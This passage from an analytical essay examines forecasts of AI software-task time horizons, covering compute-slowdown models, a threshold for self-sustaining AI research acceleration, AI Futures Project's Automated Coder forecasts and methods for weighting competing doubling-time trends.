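where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues put e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The horizon should then grow almost as fast as compute, which is what they found for OpenAI between 2018 and 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

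They then applied OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Compared with the simple trend, this delays the forecast for a one-month 50% horizon from 2029 to 2033 and for a one-month 80% horizon by seven years. The delay grows with the number of doublings that remain when the slowdown starts.

The evidence for a constant e is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. One shared slope fitted the data well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute), but the horizon levelled off somewhat at the top. If the levelling is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

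Their model assumes that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so AI researchers cannot make up for missing compute. Adding human researchers as an input changes little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption of constant growth since 2019 is a bigger problem for their dates. If the horizon has grown faster since 2024, a compute slowdown would delay it less, and it could pass a given length before the slowdown begins. If the growth rate of compute halved at the start of 2028 and the doubling time until then were 207 days, a horizon of one working year would arrive in July 2032 instead of April 2030, a delay of 27 months. With a doubling time of 131 days, the delay would be nine months, to June 2029. With 89 days, the horizon would reach that length before the slowdown began.

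### When AI research would sustain itself

Faster research could outweigh these limits. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but an acceleration with AI's help need not keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, that requires

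(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research, which is the ratio of their growth rates, is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the last factor at 6.5, from how ECI scores rise with training compute. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a 1% change in capability is 0.01 ECI points. The middle factor must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

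They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from a time when AI's benefit to engineers was still close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview, which over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would require a speed-up of almost 12-fold. Staff did report about 12-fold in October 2026, but for an unreleased model that almost certainly scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

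Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain would mean only 3% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth that covers more of the training process. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may also be growing faster, since OpenAI's internal use of coding agents has risen sharply, and faster growth would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so today's value could be higher than the average since early 2025.

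Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because AI may improve only some parts of the process. If two procedures each use half of the compute and AI reduces one's use to almost zero, total compute use falls only by about half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other procedure. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which would appear on METR's chart as a few short doublings followed by a return to the old pace. They also think the acceleration is more likely to be confined to tasks that are easy to check than to spread to all kinds of work.

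Trends alone may not reveal when the threshold has been crossed. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a similar model, progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before the pace visibly changes. METR looked for obstacles directly in its investigation at Anthropic and, according to the assessment quoted by thezvi, saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in.

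### How forecasters used the new doubling times

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how a shorter doubling time changes a forecast. The group predicts the arrival of the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months. After TH1.1 and the results for new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

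The doubling time was only part of the reason. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. By a rough calculation, three working years are 11.3 doublings away from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours (a fifth of 12 hours). Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the forecast forward by 17 months, and lowering the target to one year brings it forward by another six. The group's own model produces a smaller shift and earlier dates, partly because it allows for doublings getting easier and AI speeding up research.

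Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts remained two years apart even though they used almost the same doubling time. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference in their overall views is intuitive. When they extrapolate the progress of coding agents, Kokotajlo feels that it leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

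AI Futures Project notes that some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research even sooner, while many other researchers have longer timelines. A slower doubling time alone can't justify very late dates. Even at 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 125 working years in 2034. A forecaster who expects human-level AI only around 2050 must believe that the trend will slow sharply, or that long horizons on software tasks are a poor guide to AI's ability to do most jobs. Learning whether the doubling time is 89 or 207 days would therefore do little to change such a forecast.

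In an August 2025 survey reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 8%. The near-doubling METR has since estimated at Anthropic doesn't prove these forecasts wrong, because tripled growth is a larger change and effective compute is not the same as benchmark scores.

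### How earlier extrapolations fared

METR's long-run trend has so far underpredicted progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At the paper's headline doubling time of 212 days, the horizon would have reached 3.1 hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. METR measured 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval is 5 hours. The 104-day doubling time for 2024 models, which Kwa and colleagues considered too uncertain to rely on, would have predicted 10 hours.

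That is one good forecast from a trend based on very few models, and it doesn't show that short trends are reliable in general. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted through November 2025 also used recent data, and its forecast failed within days.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case the faster pace was real. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In her follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, she noted that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which convinced her more than the uncertain 12-hour estimate of its horizon. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the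 end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

If the horizon was 12 hours in February, a forecast of 24 hours for December implies one doubling in 11 months, while a forecast of 100 hours implies a doubling every 108 days. METR's 2026 results can't settle which forecast was better, because its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol alone range from 11 hours to more than 270. Other forecasters also expected too little. According to thezvi, Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, but METR estimated a speed-up of about two times at Anthropic.

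Forecasts based on strong acceleration have erred in the other direction. AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described progress accelerating until AI takes over AI research. In August 2026, the group estimated that actual progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group is grading its own work, and the result depends on which measures it includes. Lifland also recalls that his earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. He gave 2030 as his own median because he distrusted the model, and he now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

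The record so far, which covers less than two years, suggests that a seven-month doubling time was too long and that the *AI 2027* scenario was somewhat too fast. A wide range of forecasts lies between the two.

### Weighting several trends

A forecaster who can't tell which trend is right can give each one a probability. The weights below are invented, but the dates follow from the calculations above. In the last row, the doubling time is 207 days until the end of 2027 and twice that afterwards.

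| Trend | Weight | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15% | November 2027 | August 2029 |
| 131 days, each doubling 10% shorter | 15% | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 131 days | 35% | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| 207 days | 20% | April 2030 | March 2034 |
| 207 days, then a compute slowdown | 15% | July 2032 | June 2040 |

Adding the weights gives a 15% chance of a one-year horizon by the end of 2027, 65% by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2030. Someone who used only the 131-day trend would forecast September 2028 and overlook the 35% chance of a delay of a year and a half or more. Accounting for uncertainty about the starting horizon would make these probabilities rise more gradually, because each date could easily be several months off.

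When combining forecasts from different doubling times, it is better to average probabilities than horizons, because the fastest trend dominates an average of horizons. By the end of 2028, the horizon would be about 23 working years if it doubled every 89 days, 1.6 years if it doubled every 131 days, and two and a half months if it doubled every 207 days. The average of the three is more than eight years, while the middle value is 1.6 years.

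Leaving out a trend can shift the result as much as changing a weight. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss imagines someone who believes in superexponential growth and gives equal weight to Moss's quadratic and power-law curves. For an 80% horizon of 125 years on randomly chosen tasks, those curves give average dates of December 2030 and September 2031, which average to about the end of April 2031. Adding the straight line, which gives August 2034, and weighting all three equally moves the average to June 2032.

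In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project combines different kinds of evidence as well as different curves. It considers time horizons alone a weak basis for a forecast, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs or how strongly the trend will bend. It added one method based on the leading AI company's revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up coding. The coding method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

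All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the coding method before he set his own values for it. Those inputs strongly affect the dates. If the current speed-up were 1.2 instead of 2, Kokotajlo's calculation would give a date a year later.

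Each forecaster weights the three methods and then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead, the third author, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so regulation or voluntary pauses would mean later dates.

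How much a new measurement should change the weights depends on its precision. After a year, trends with doubling times of 89 and 131 days are 1.3 doublings apart. With METR's historical error of about a factor of two in each direction, a result exactly on one of the trends would favour that trend by roughly 28 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 97%. With an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the same result would favour it by only 2.6 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 72%.
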